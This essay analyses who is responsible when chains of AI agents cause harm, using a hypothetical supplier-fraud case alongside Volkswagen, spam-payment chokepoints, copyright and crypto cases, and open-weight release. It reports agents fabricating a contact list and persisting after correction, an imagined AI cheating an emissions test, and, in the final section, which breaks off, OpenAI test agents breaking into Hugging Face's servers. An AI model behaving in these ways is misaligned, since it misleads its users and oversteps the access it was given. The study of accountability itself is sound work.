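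A form may not be enough between companies because, as Reid and colleagues point out, two organisations can give the same field different meanings. For example, Y's agent might mark a supplier as "verified" because its registration number is valid, while X's engineers have built their agent to treat "verified" as proof that someone has looked into the business. Each agent does what its designers intended. Neither company can fix the mismatch alone, but either could have asked the other what "verified" meant.

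Shared files can cause a similar problem. In 2025, several agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that came across the file treated it as evidence that the list was real. Four agents searched for the contacts for four days, although people repeatedly told them that the contacts didn't exist. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. The designers of a shared workspace can do this without predicting what any agent will invent.

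X's designers could not have found every problem by testing their own agent, because agents that pass their tests separately can still fail together. A proper test would have meant running all three agents together for some time, which X could not do without help from Y and Z. But X's designers could have read about how such systems tend to fail. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, agents planned, carried out and criticised a task in turn. A bad plan at the start was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. Another study found that when two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. X's designers therefore had good reason to doubt that a later agent would catch Y's mistake.

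Designers also choose what to log, which affects whether anyone can explain the payment afterwards. Each company usually keeps its own logs, so nobody can reconstruct the whole sequence unless the companies have arranged to combine them. Even complete logs may not reveal a decisive mistake, because harm sometimes comes from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance who will answer for a system, which is close to Thompson's remedy for governments.

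Logs of single purchases can also fail to reveal a pattern. The log of the cardboard purchase shows a valid order and a matching invoice. Z's staff would have to follow up many such payments to learn that newly registered firms often vanish with the deposit. Percy and Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, recommend more of this monitoring of outcomes. A company that does it will know more about such problems, so it will have less excuse if they happen again.

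### Incentives

Developers decide what to reward in training, but the model may learn more than they wanted. For example, developers train language models to be agreeable to users. As a side effect, when several of these models discuss a question, they tend to adopt whatever seems to be the majority view, even when it is wrong. Researchers have documented this, so a developer who builds a system of agents that check each other's work should expect it.

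Managers also reward results, and their rewards can shape software that no manager wrote, as in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. The software turned on the pollution controls during the test and turned them off on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

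Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, examine how people and software together produced the Volkswagen emissions fraud. Senior managers had told the engineers to reach a certain level of performance and to pass the emissions test. According to the managers, the engineers realised that they could not do both without more investment, were afraid to say so, and wrote the cheating software on their own initiative. This account suits the managers and may not be true. Even if it is, the managers chose the two goals and created a company in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

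Johnson and Verdicchio call this combination triadic agency. A user gives a designer a goal, the designer makes an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact causes the result. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, which here is Volkswagen's management, not the drivers. The fraud needed all three, but only the managers and engineers had intentions, so only they could be responsible for it.

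Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI comes up with the same trick. Since they think software cannot be malicious or negligent, they would ask what the managers had in mind when they delegated the goal. They would also ask whether anyone told the AI's builders that it must use only legal solutions, and whether the builders ignored that instruction or failed to ask.

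In this version, nobody at Volkswagen has to know about the cheating. The engineers in the real case knew what their software did and could have refused to write it, whereas the managers in the imaginary case can more convincingly say they didn't know. Whether they should have known depends on whether a competent manager would expect an AI with those goals to find an illegal shortcut. Such an expectation was speculative in 2018, but it is much less so now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems to get a better test score.

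Johnson and Verdicchio hold only humans responsible on practical grounds, arguing that responsibility motivates people to prevent harm and so belongs with those who can prevent it. This is a good argument for making managers answer for the software and pay for the damage, but a weaker one for blaming them, since punishing someone can have useful effects even if they don't deserve it.

Incentives can also discourage a company from fixing a fault it knows about. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth over a tool called nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate but kept using it because fewer than 1 per cent of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision, using the tool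 only as a guide. If the allegation is true, the company had the knowledge that blame requires and a financial reason not to act on it.

Something similar could happen at X without anyone knowing of a fault. Suppose X charges customers a fifth of what it saves them, and calculates the saving when its agent places an order. X then earns its fee on the cardboard that never arrives. Nobody at X loses money when customers deal with fraudsters, even though the staff don't want that to happen. The executives who set the fee could have foreseen this without knowing anything about AI.

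It is harder to say who chooses the rewards that competition creates. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes how competition encourages AI companies to develop more capable systems at the expense of safety. Hilbert quotes Anthropic's concern, expressed when it dropped a safety pledge in 2026, that one developer might pause to add safeguards while others went ahead without them. He argues that if competition leads companies to release systems early and learn from what goes wrong, they should watch those systems more closely afterwards and quickly compensate anyone harmed.

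### Permissions

The people who grant permissions need less foresight than the people who design agents. Z's agent cannot lose more than £50,000 on a single invoice, whether the cause is fraud, a misplaced decimal point or something nobody has thought of. The retailer could have known this before it signed up. Permissions therefore partly answer Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines, much as a mechanical limit would have in the care home.

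Reducing Z's limit tenfold, to £5,000 per invoice, would not be enough by itself, because a fraudster could still collect £40,000 by sending eight invoices. Z would also need to limit the total that its agent could pay to one new supplier.

People can easily grant the right to delegate by accident. The manager asked X's agent to find savings and never gave Y's agent authority to spend the retailer's money. But Y's agent could ask Z's agent to pay, and Z's agent accepted the request as if it had come from the retailer. Security engineers call a program like Z's agent a confused deputy because it misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. According to Reid and colleagues, agents built on language models are especially prone to this mistake because developers don't usually train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

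They recommend that each agent pass on only the authority the next one needs, and that agents check for approval again before every sensitive action. X would then have given Y's agent permission only to search for suppliers. Z's agent would have had to confirm the payment with the retailer, however convincing the request from Y's agent looked.

An agent with network access may follow links and connect to systems that nobody considered when approving it. Whoever grants that access cannot list all of these systems in advance, but can restrict the agent to a list of approved ones.

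Permissions matter most when an action is hard to undo. Once Z's agent has sent the deposit, the retailer can recover it only with the recipient's cooperation or through a legal process, and both are much slower than a bank transfer. Requiring a person to approve every action isn't necessarily the safest approach, because agents can produce requests faster than people can consider them, and tired reviewers start approving them by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high in impact, and a first payment of £40,000 to an unknown supplier meets all three criteria.

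### Hilbert's layers and questions

Hilbert sorts the human choices behind an AI system into five layers.

- **Layer 0, the objective.** Investors and developers choose what the system should optimise.
- **Layer 1, training.** Developers choose its data and architecture, and correct its behaviour.
- **Layer 2, deployment.** A deployer chooses what to use it for, who can use it and what safeguards to add.
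- **Layer 3, use.** A user gives it instructions.
- **Layer 4, duty of care.** Users and operators watch for harm and respond to it.

For each layer, he then asks whose decision it was, whether the decision contributed to the harm and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and how large each party's share of the responsibility is.

People are most culpable for a result they wanted, less for one they knew would happen, and less still for one they were reckless or careless about. For harmful behaviour that emerges in training, Hilbert would ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have made it less likely. For users, he would ask whether their instructions were the main cause and whether they got around reasonable safeguards. Each party's share of responsibility depends on the answers. If nobody can separate the contributions, he would apply joint and several liability, under which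 the victim can make any one of the wrongdoers pay for everything.

Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over AI and social media algorithms, claims that the chain of human intentions behind an AI system never breaks. Every machine learning system needs an objective before it can learn, and people supply it. If one model trains another, or agents direct other agents, the chain gets longer and the connection weaker, but it still starts with people. The chain would break only if a system replaced its objective with one that didn't derive from human input, and he says no such system exists.

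Even if Hilbert is right that human choices lie behind every output, this establishes only causal responsibility, which few people deny. Whoever decided to train language models to predict the next word is at the start of many causal chains, perhaps including the one that led to the cardboard purchase, but it would be absurd to ask them why nobody checked the supplier. Hilbert's framework depends mostly on whether people could have foreseen the outcome, and sometimes they could not have.

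His layers also describe a single system, whereas the cardboard purchase involved three. One could adapt them by applying them to each connection separately. X is a deployer to the retailer but a user of Y's service, and Y is a user of Z's. So X has a duty to notice when Y's results go wrong, and Y has a similar duty towards Z's, but nobody has a duty to examine the whole route from the manager's request to the payment. Hilbert describes supply chains with several companies as a gap in existing law, which he would fill partly by borrowing from American pollution cleanup rules.

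### The choices behind the cardboard purchase

The table below applies Hilbert's first two questions to the purchase and adds a precaution that each person or team could have taken.

| Choice | Who made it | What was foreseeable | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the lowest quote | Y's product team | A firm that won't deliver can undercut every honest one | Compare prices only among suppliers with a record of deliveries |
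| Accept any valid registration number | Y's product team | Fraudsters can register companies | Check how long the firm has existed and whether it has traded |
| Rely on Y's results | X's engineers | Later agents often miss earlier mistakes | Agree with Y on what it must check, and reject incomplete results |
| Keep separate logs | Engineers at X, Y and Z | Nobody could easily trace a failure across all three companies | Use one order number and agree to share records |
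| Charge a fee when the agent places an order | X's executives | X would earn money from orders that never arrived | Charge the fee on delivery |
| Act on payment requests from Y's agent | Z's engineers | An agent without authority to spend could trigger a payment | Confirm with the retailer first |
| Pay any matching invoice under £50,000 | Z's product managers | Fraudsters could keep their invoices under the limit | Delay first payments to new suppliers |
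| Accept Z's limit | The retailer's finance staff | One mistake could cost almost £50,000 | Set a lower total for new suppliers |
| Ask for a saving of a tenth | The retailer's manager | Quality might suffer, but fraud was a less obvious risk | Restrict the search to approved suppliers |

A table like this makes people look more careless than they were, because it lists only the precautions that would have helped with this loss and omits those the same people might have taken against losses that never happened. It would be fairer to ask which precautions a sensible person would have taken beforehand, given what they knew and how much money and effort each would have required.

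By that standard, the manager has the best excuse. She asked for an ordinary saving and used a service that X sold for that purpose. Y's product team has one of the worst, because its objective favoured fraudsters and checking a company's age takes little effort. X and Z can point out that Y could have prevented the loss, and Y can say the same about them. They would all be right, which is a reason to divide the loss among them rather than excuse everyone.

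### Processes that continue whoever takes part

The table assumes that different human choices would have led to a different outcome, but in some situations they might not have. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch defines RAAPs as processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His simplest example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and she hurries to catch up. The people at the front choose the way, but different people may be at the front at different times. To keep one person from going to the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

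In Critch's main example, companies start using software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too fast for people to follow, and eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. In one variation, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand more reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps pushing companies towards faster production.

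Critch wrote the post mainly to describe such problems, not solve them, and he doesn't say that competition excuses anyone. But someone could use his idea to make a strong case that nobody was to blame for losses like the retailer's.

17. Customers prefer fast, cheap services, so a payment company that stops to check new suppliers will lose customers to companies that don't.
18. So if Z had added a check, its customers would have moved to a competitor, and retailers would have continued to pay fake suppliers about as often as before.
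19. X and Y were in the same position, and so were the companies that might have replaced them.
20. So no single company could have prevented retailers from losing money in this way.
21. By premise 5, people are blameworthy only for outcomes that they could have prevented, so nobody at these companies is blameworthy for those losses.

Z's risk officer could use this argument. She did not change the payment rule because customers disliked delays, and if she had, the fraudsters might have collected their deposits through another company.

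Her defence depends on what counts as preventing an outcome. She could not have stopped retailers in general from losing money, but she could have stopped Z from sending the money, which is enough for the control condition as Porter and colleagues state it. This seems right, because someone who buys stolen goods is not innocent just because the thief could have found another buyer. Competition can still reduce her blame. She has a poor excuse for leaving out the check if Z would have lost only a few customers, but a much better one if the check would have bankrupted the company.

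Competition may also be weaker than premise 17 suggests. One reader of Critch's post objected that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and that customers may react against automation. Reid and colleagues found some evidence for this when they consulted industry representatives in 2026. Some companies, particularly in regulated sectors such as finance, were worried about their reputations and about breaking regulations, so they gave their customer-facing agents narrow tasks and strict limits, even though this made the agents less flexible. Start-ups were more willing to take risks. So competition limits some companies much more than others, and each company that uses it as an excuse should have to show what it would have lost by taking a precaution.

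### Who sets the incentives?

Premise 17 also assumes that market rewards are fixed, although people can change many of them. If Z's contracts make retailers bear the cost of fraud, checking new suppliers costs Z money and earns it nothing. If a law made payment companies refund deposits they sent to fake suppliers, the same check could save Z money. Even in Critch's story, the courts can't restrain the companies partly because competition law focuses on consumer welfare and the companies sell cheap goods, and a legislature could change that law.

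Knowledge at Wharton's *Who's Accountable When AI Fails* divides accountability in a similar way. Organisations must give their staff suitable guardrails and incentives, while legislators, regulators and courts must make sure that companies don't profit from causing harm. So if every payment company leaves out the same check, it makes sense to question the people who write the industry's rules as well as those who run the companies.

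Rules of this kind can work. Hilbert notes that the United States had dozens of aircraft hijackings a year until the government made passenger screening compulsory in 1973, after which there were almost none. An airline that screened passengers on its own might have lost some to airlines with shorter queues, but once every airline had to screen, none could gain customers by refusing.

New rules could also give employees more power to refuse harmful work. Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a profession like medicine, with a duty to put public welfare before business. Without such a duty, an engineer at Volkswagen who refused to write the cheating software might have expected her managers to find someone else who would. If all engineers needed a licence and could lose it for writing such software, her replacement would have had the same reason to refuse, and the software might not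 have been written.

Critch would probably accept much of this. He says that individual choices and competitive pressure can both explain the same outcome, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. He wants companies and AI systems to have better aims, and he also wants to reduce competitive pressure and design markets that encourage cooperation. His argument gives good reason to think that replacing Z's managers might not achieve much, but not that nobody could achieve anything.

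The difficult cases are those where nobody has authority over all the competitors. A company can sometimes impose a precaution on a whole market if everyone depends on its services, but most companies cannot. Governments also compete with each other. If one country made payment companies refund the deposits, some might move to a country that didn't. International bodies can help governments agree on a common rule but usually cannot force them to adopt it.

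Suppose Z checks new suppliers as carefully as it can afford to, and its government proposes an international rule that other governments reject. Z's staff and its government can both justify what they did. The governments that rejected the rule have to explain why, and some of them may be to blame. But if each had good reason to think the others would not comply, perhaps no company or government could have changed the incentives alone, and perhaps none of them is to blame for the continuing losses.

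## Can anyone stop a system that has no centre?

Even when nobody can change the incentives in a market, someone may be able to withhold a service that everyone in it needs. The fraudster who took the retailer's £40,000 can register a new company every week and write from a new email address each time. But he has to receive the money somewhere, and opening a business bank account usually takes longer than registering a company. If most fraudsters of this kind used the same few banks, staff at those banks could prevent much of the fraud without identifying the fraudsters.

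Those banks would be a chokepoint, a service or decision that much of a distributed system depends on and that someone could use to stop or change the system. A network can have a chokepoint even if nobody runs all of it, because it may be decentralised in one layer and concentrated in another. On the internet, for example, anyone can send email from their own computer, but most Western online shops rely on Visa and Mastercard to get paid. A layer is a chokepoint only if it has few suppliers and replacing one would be slow or expensive for a customer.

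### Following the money behind spam

*Click Trajectories* (2011), a computer science study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, looked for chokepoints in the trade behind junk email by tracing what happened between the arrival of an advertisement and the delivery of the goods. In October 2010, for example, a network of hijacked computers called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. The link used a domain name from a Russian registrar. A server in China directed the buyer's browser to a machine in Brazil, which supplied the shop's web pages. A machine in Turkey took the card details, a bank in Azerbaijan received the payment, and a supplier in Chennai posted the goods.

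Most spammers didn't run the shops they advertised. They worked on commission for affiliate programmes, businesses that supplied the shop pages and arranged payment and delivery. To find these programmes, the researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam. Their software visited sites on the domains behind 98 per cent of those addresses and grouped pages with similar content. The researchers identified 45 programmes and shop brands that sold pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software.

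The researchers then tried to buy 120 items, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and the card issuer supplied records showing that only 13 banks were collecting the payments. When the researchers weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods.

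| Layer | Concentration | Cost of replacing a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One Russian registrar handled almost 40 per cent of the domains | Often under $1 for a new domain |
| Web hosting | 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind over 80 per cent of the spam | As little as $30 a month |
| Merchant banks | Three banks handled over 95 per cent of the goods | At least five days, and some revenue withheld |

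Hosting was also fairly concentrated, but a spammer who lost one host could quickly rent another. Far fewer banks would knowingly take such customers. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found that many programmes had changed banks, mostly to others already in the study. The only new bank was in Azerbaijan, and three large pharmacy programmes had moved to it.

The 95 per cent figure covers only three kinds of goods. It also depends on the assumption that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, although the researchers had bought from only a few of those sites. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that much spam doesn't sell goods directly and that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

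### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Visa tightened its rules for high-risk sellers in June 2011. Companies whose products the spammers were counterfeiting also began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and could fine it. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the results by tracking 40 affiliate programmes over two years, using records of 429 successful orders.

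The most determined campaign began in November 2011, when a large software company set out to complain about every programme that sold counterfeit software. Slides by Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, identify the company as Microsoft. After nearly all the complaints the researchers knew about, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days. A participant in a Russian-speaking forum soon wrote, with some exaggeration, that all the software programmes had closed. Two kept their banks by removing the company's products and selling counterfeits of other brands, since the card networks' rules allowed only a brand's owner to complain about counterfeits of it.

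McCoy and colleagues compared 48 accounts that had attracted complaints with 185 that hadn't. After an account went out of use, the programme's next sale went through the same bank in 11 per cent of cases with a complaint and 36 per cent of cases without. But the researchers could never buy from the programme again in almost the same share of cases, 21 per cent with a complaint and 18 per cent without. So most complaints made sellers change banks but didn't put them out of business. The software campaign seems to have done more, since the researchers could never buy again in 38 per cent of software cases with a complaint and 18 per cent without, although the 38 per cent represents only six accounts.

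Changing banks was expensive. Banks commonly held back a tenth of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who had to leave could lose all the money held, often more than $1 million. Pharmacies survived better than software sellers, but they had to take precautions that drove away customers. One programme demanded photo identification from new buyers, and an affiliate complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders now went through. Other programmes disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics.

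The banks could have closed these accounts all along, but they started doing so when someone told them which accounts to close and the card networks threatened them with fines. The chokepoint gave some people the power to intervene, but they needed information and incentives to use it. The complainants also had to start again each time a seller found another bank.

### From Grokster to Cox

The spammers had no alternative to banks, but some people have deliberately built networks that don't depend on any one company, and courts have had to decide whether the builders are responsible for what users do. Napster, an early music-sharing service, kept a central index of its users' songs, and court orders concerning that index led Napster to close in 2001. Grokster and StreamCast then distributed software that let users find files on each other's computers without an index run by either company.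 People could have gone on copying music even if both companies had closed.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court nevertheless held that the companies could be liable for their users' copying. The test, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, is whether a business distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The companies had courted former Napster users, made more from advertising the more people used the software, and done nothing to filter out copyrighted files. The Court said that failing to filter would not have been enough by itself. Liability depended on why the companies had distributed the software, so their inability to control it afterwards was no defence.

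Cox Communications, an American internet provider, did have control, because it could disconnect any subscriber. Sony and other music companies sued it for not disconnecting repeat infringers. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), they relied on more than 163,000 notices of infringement. They argued that Cox kept these subscribers for their subscription fees, while it disconnected customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, an appeal court then rejected their claim of vicarious liability, which applies to those who profit from infringement they have the power to supervise. It ordered a new calculation of damages for their other claim, contributory liability.

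In March 2026, the Supreme Court decided that claim in Cox's favour as well. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* summarises the majority's view that a provider isn't liable merely because it keeps serving known infringers. The music companies had to show that Cox wanted people to use its service for infringement, which they could do only by showing that Cox had encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

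Before the Supreme Court decided Cox v. Sony, many lower courts had held a business liable if it knew about particular infringements and materially contributed to them. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but wanted to keep the material contribution test. Under the majority's rule, Grokster would probably still lose because it tried to attract infringers. However, an internet provider can avoid liability even if it knows about infringers and has the power to disconnect them.

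Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* lists generative AI services among the businesses that the ruling could affect. But the ruling is about copyright, and other kinds of harm may fall under different rules, such as negligence. The ruling also doesn't show that Cox's managers behaved well, because people who aren't liable for damages can still owe an explanation.

### Ooki DAO

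Grokster was a company that someone could sue. In 2021, the founders of bZeroX, which ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, transferred control of the platform to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which later became Ooki DAO. Holders of a digital token vote on what a DAO does, and programs carry out many of their decisions. One of the founders told community members that after the transfer, the founders could do nothing if regulators asked them to comply with the law.

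The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for offering leveraged trading without registering. The DAO had no office, so the Commission delivered the legal documents through the website's help chat and an online forum. In June 2023, a federal judge in California ruled that the DAO could be sued as an association and ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The founders had already paid $250,000 to settle a separate case.

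Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, so the judge gave a default judgment without hearing a full defence. It's also unclear who was responsible. The Commission had treated everyone who voted with their tokens as a member of the association. One commissioner, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would punish people for taking part in governance, perhaps including some who voted to make the platform safer. Someone with few tokens could rarely change the result of a vote, so they had much less control than the founders had when designing the transfer.

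### Tornado Cash

The founders of Tornado Cash gave up more control than the founders of bZeroX. Tornado Cash makes cryptocurrency hard to trace. Users deposit money in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different account. To withdraw, they provide a cryptographic proof that they made a deposit, which doesn't reveal which one. Programs called smart contracts hold the pools and run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. In 2020, the founders gave up their power to change the main contracts, so even they could not freeze a thief's deposit.

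The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. Six of its users sued. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeal court ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts weren't property that the Treasury could block under the sanctions law, because nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

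The judges were deciding only what counts as property under a 1977 statute. Whether the people who wrote the contracts had done anything wrong was a separate issue, raised when prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the founders. In 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

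Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports the defence's argument that Storm only wrote open-source code and did not control how others used it. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes an April 2026 hearing at which his lawyers asked for an acquittal. They said maintaining a legal service for ordinary people did not make him guilty of helping the criminals who also used it. The prosecutors replied that he had helped money launderers and profited from them. Judge Katherine Polk Failla did not rule at the hearing. Prosecutors had asked to retry Storm in October on the two undecided charges.

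Both sides have a point, because Storm controlled some parts of Tornado Cash and not others. The founders could not change the pools after 2020, but they still ran the website through which most people reached them. In 2022, they blocked accounts under sanctions from using the site, although anyone with enough skill could get around the block. It would be unfair to blame Storm for not freezing deposits when he had no power to do so. But it is fair to ask why he kept maintaining the website when he knew that thieves were using it, and why the founders gave up control of the pools. They may have had a good answer to the second question, since if they could freeze a pool, a hacker or a repressive government could force them to do it.

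### The suppliers that AI agents depend on

Most AI agents are much easier to stop than Tornado Cash. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using public information as of the end of 2025. Almost all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers with their own models. If OpenAI stopped serving a company whose agents could only use GPT, those agents would stop working, whoever had designed them.

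The spam study suggests asking how quickly the company could find a replacement. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose models from different developers, so if one developer refused a customer, that customer might switch to another. To stop that customer, several competing developers would have to refuse at the same time.

Twenty of the agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools such as databases and calendars. Nobody needs permission to use the protocol, so its designers cannot use it to stop an agent, just as the designer of a standard electrical plug cannot turn off the electricity. More power lies with the people who run tool registries, the online directories where developers and agents find tools, because they can remove a dangerous tool. But agents that have already installed the tool may go on using it.

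Cloud hosts can switch off agents that run on their computers, and payment services can refuse to send an agent's money. Judging by the spam trade, payment services would be harder to replace than hosts. An agent that can pay in cryptocurrency might not need payment services, but it would still have to find sellers who accept that currency.

Users can often stop their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them, though an undocumented one may exist. Some business platforms only allowed a customer to stop all its agents together or withdraw them from use. If one agent made a suspicious payment, a retailer that used the others for deliveries and customer service would hesitate to shut them all down.

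Outsiders have a different problem, because they may not know they are dealing with an agent. Developers of only seven agents published the stable identifiers that a website would need to recognise the agent. Traffic from six others looked like that of a person using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could check where they came from.

Someone who can stop an agent may also not know there is a reason to. Suppose the agents at X, Y and Z all used Claude. Anthropic could have stopped any of them, but its staff would have seen, at most, a search for cheap cardboard, a comparison of quotes and an invoice that matched an order. The bank that held the shell company's account was in a better position, because it might have seen a three-week-old company receive several large deposits from retailers, withdraw each one immediately and never pay a supplier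 or an employee.

### Releasing a model's weights

These controls depend on someone still running the model or a service that the agent needs. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can't take the copies back or see how people use them. Users can retrain a copy so it no longer refuses harmful requests, then share the new version. Pausing training, as some developers did in 2026, has no effect on models that people have already downloaded.

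The decision to release a model is the developer's last chance to control it, like the decision the founders of Tornado Cash made in 2020. Other people still have some control afterwards. The largest models need more computing power than most users own, so cloud hosts can refuse to run them. Websites that distribute models can delete a dangerous version, although other copies will survive. An agent that buys things still needs a way to pay. But a small model that writes fraudulent emails on someone's laptop needs none of these services.

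Since the developer can't correct a mistake after release, its staff have to consider foreseeable harms beforehand. Predicting that "someone will misuse this" is too vague to help them choose a precaution. If they predict that people with no training will be able to break into a bank's computers, they can ask specialists to test whether the model makes this possible. The specialists should test it with its refusals removed, because some users will remove them. If the model fails the test, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model as a service, from which it can still exclude people. A more cautious developer might offer every model as a service first and release the weights only after seeing how people misuse it. This would not reveal every danger, since someone might later invent a tool that makes an old model much more harmful.

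There are good reasons to release weights. Researchers can examine the model, hospitals can use it without sending patients' records to another company, and customers don't have to worry that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will cut them off. Some developers release weights partly so that no single party can control the model's use. A developer may also argue that its release makes little difference because similar models are already available. This excuse is much better if the developer has compared the models than if it has just assumed they are equally dangerous.

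The developer is responsible for deciding to release the weights, given what its staff knew or could have found out at the time, but not for everything that people later do with a copy. A fraudster who retrains the model to deceive retailers is to blame for the fraud, and a company that offers the altered model to the public becomes its deployer.

### Does the power to stop something create a duty to stop it?

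The argument for a duty is simple.

22. A person who knows that a serious harm is happening, and can stop it at little cost to anyone, has a duty to stop it.
23. People who control chokepoints sometimes know of such harms and can stop them at little cost.
24. So these people sometimes have a duty to stop a harm, even if they did not cause it and nobody runs the system as a whole.

Premise 22 is a moral claim, and the law often requires less. Under the Supreme Court's decision, for example, Cox was not liable even if it knew about infringers and could have disconnected them. But someone can accept premise 22 and still think Cox did nothing wrong, because its knowledge was doubtful and disconnecting people has serious drawbacks.

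The banks in the spam trade could be fairly sure which accounts to close, because someone had bought a counterfeit product and traced the payment. A notice to Cox meant only that a monitoring firm had linked a copied file to an internet connection. A family, a hotel or a university might share that connection, and no court had examined the accusation. Cox may have known that many of its subscribers were infringing without knowing who in a household was responsible.

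If knowledge creates a duty, companies have a reason to avoid finding things out. People who control a chokepoint should therefore have some duty to investigate signs of harm that a competent person would take seriously. For a bank, this might mean asking a new company why it withdraws every deposit as soon as it arrives. But a model developer that tried to find every fraud would have to inspect a great deal of its customers' private work, so its duty to investigate should be narrower.

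The drawbacks of an intervention include the harm it does to other people. Closing the account of a counterfeit software business mostly hurts the business, but disconnecting a household because a boy copied some songs may prevent his sister from doing her schoolwork. People who design a service can reduce this harm in advance by making it possible to block a single payment or pause a single agent. If they provide only a switch that turns everything off, they are partly responsible when customers don't dare to use it.

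The most serious objection to a broad duty is that it would turn intermediaries into censors. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything. The payment companies used the same power that later worked against sellers of counterfeit software, and it would work equally well against a newspaper. Even in the spam trade, Levchenko and colleagues doubted whether all the sales were illegal in the countries where the banks were based. If companies are punished for harms they allow but not for customers they wrongly exclude, they will exclude anyone who looks risky, most of whom will have no way to appeal.

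This is a good reason to limit the duty, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. The more damage a mistaken intervention would do, the more evidence someone should need before intervening. A suspicious pattern of withdrawals would have been enough for the shell company's bank to hold its deposits for a day and ask for proof that it had ever delivered any cardboard, because an honest supplier would have suffered only a small delay. Cutting a company off from every bank could destroy it, so that should require much stronger evidence and a chance to appeal. When it's unclear whether something is illegal, a court should usually decide, rather than a payment company's staff.

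A duty that applies only to people with the power to stop something would also reward builders who give up that power to avoid the duty, as the founders of bZeroX tried to do. Builders who give up that power should have to justify doing so. A developer might release a model's weights so that a government can't cut off its critics' access, and others can weigh that reason against the risk of misuse. Wanting to be unable to comply with regulators is a much worse reason.

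## What had people decided before AI agents caused harm in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI told them to, but its staff had designed the agents' environment, could have stopped the test, and had seen agents misbehave in the same test two weeks earlier. This case tests premise 10 better than the cardboard purchase does, because there is a record of what real people knew and when.

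### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each task gives an agent a target program and a particular vulnerability. The agent must prove it has broken in by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI gave these tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do.

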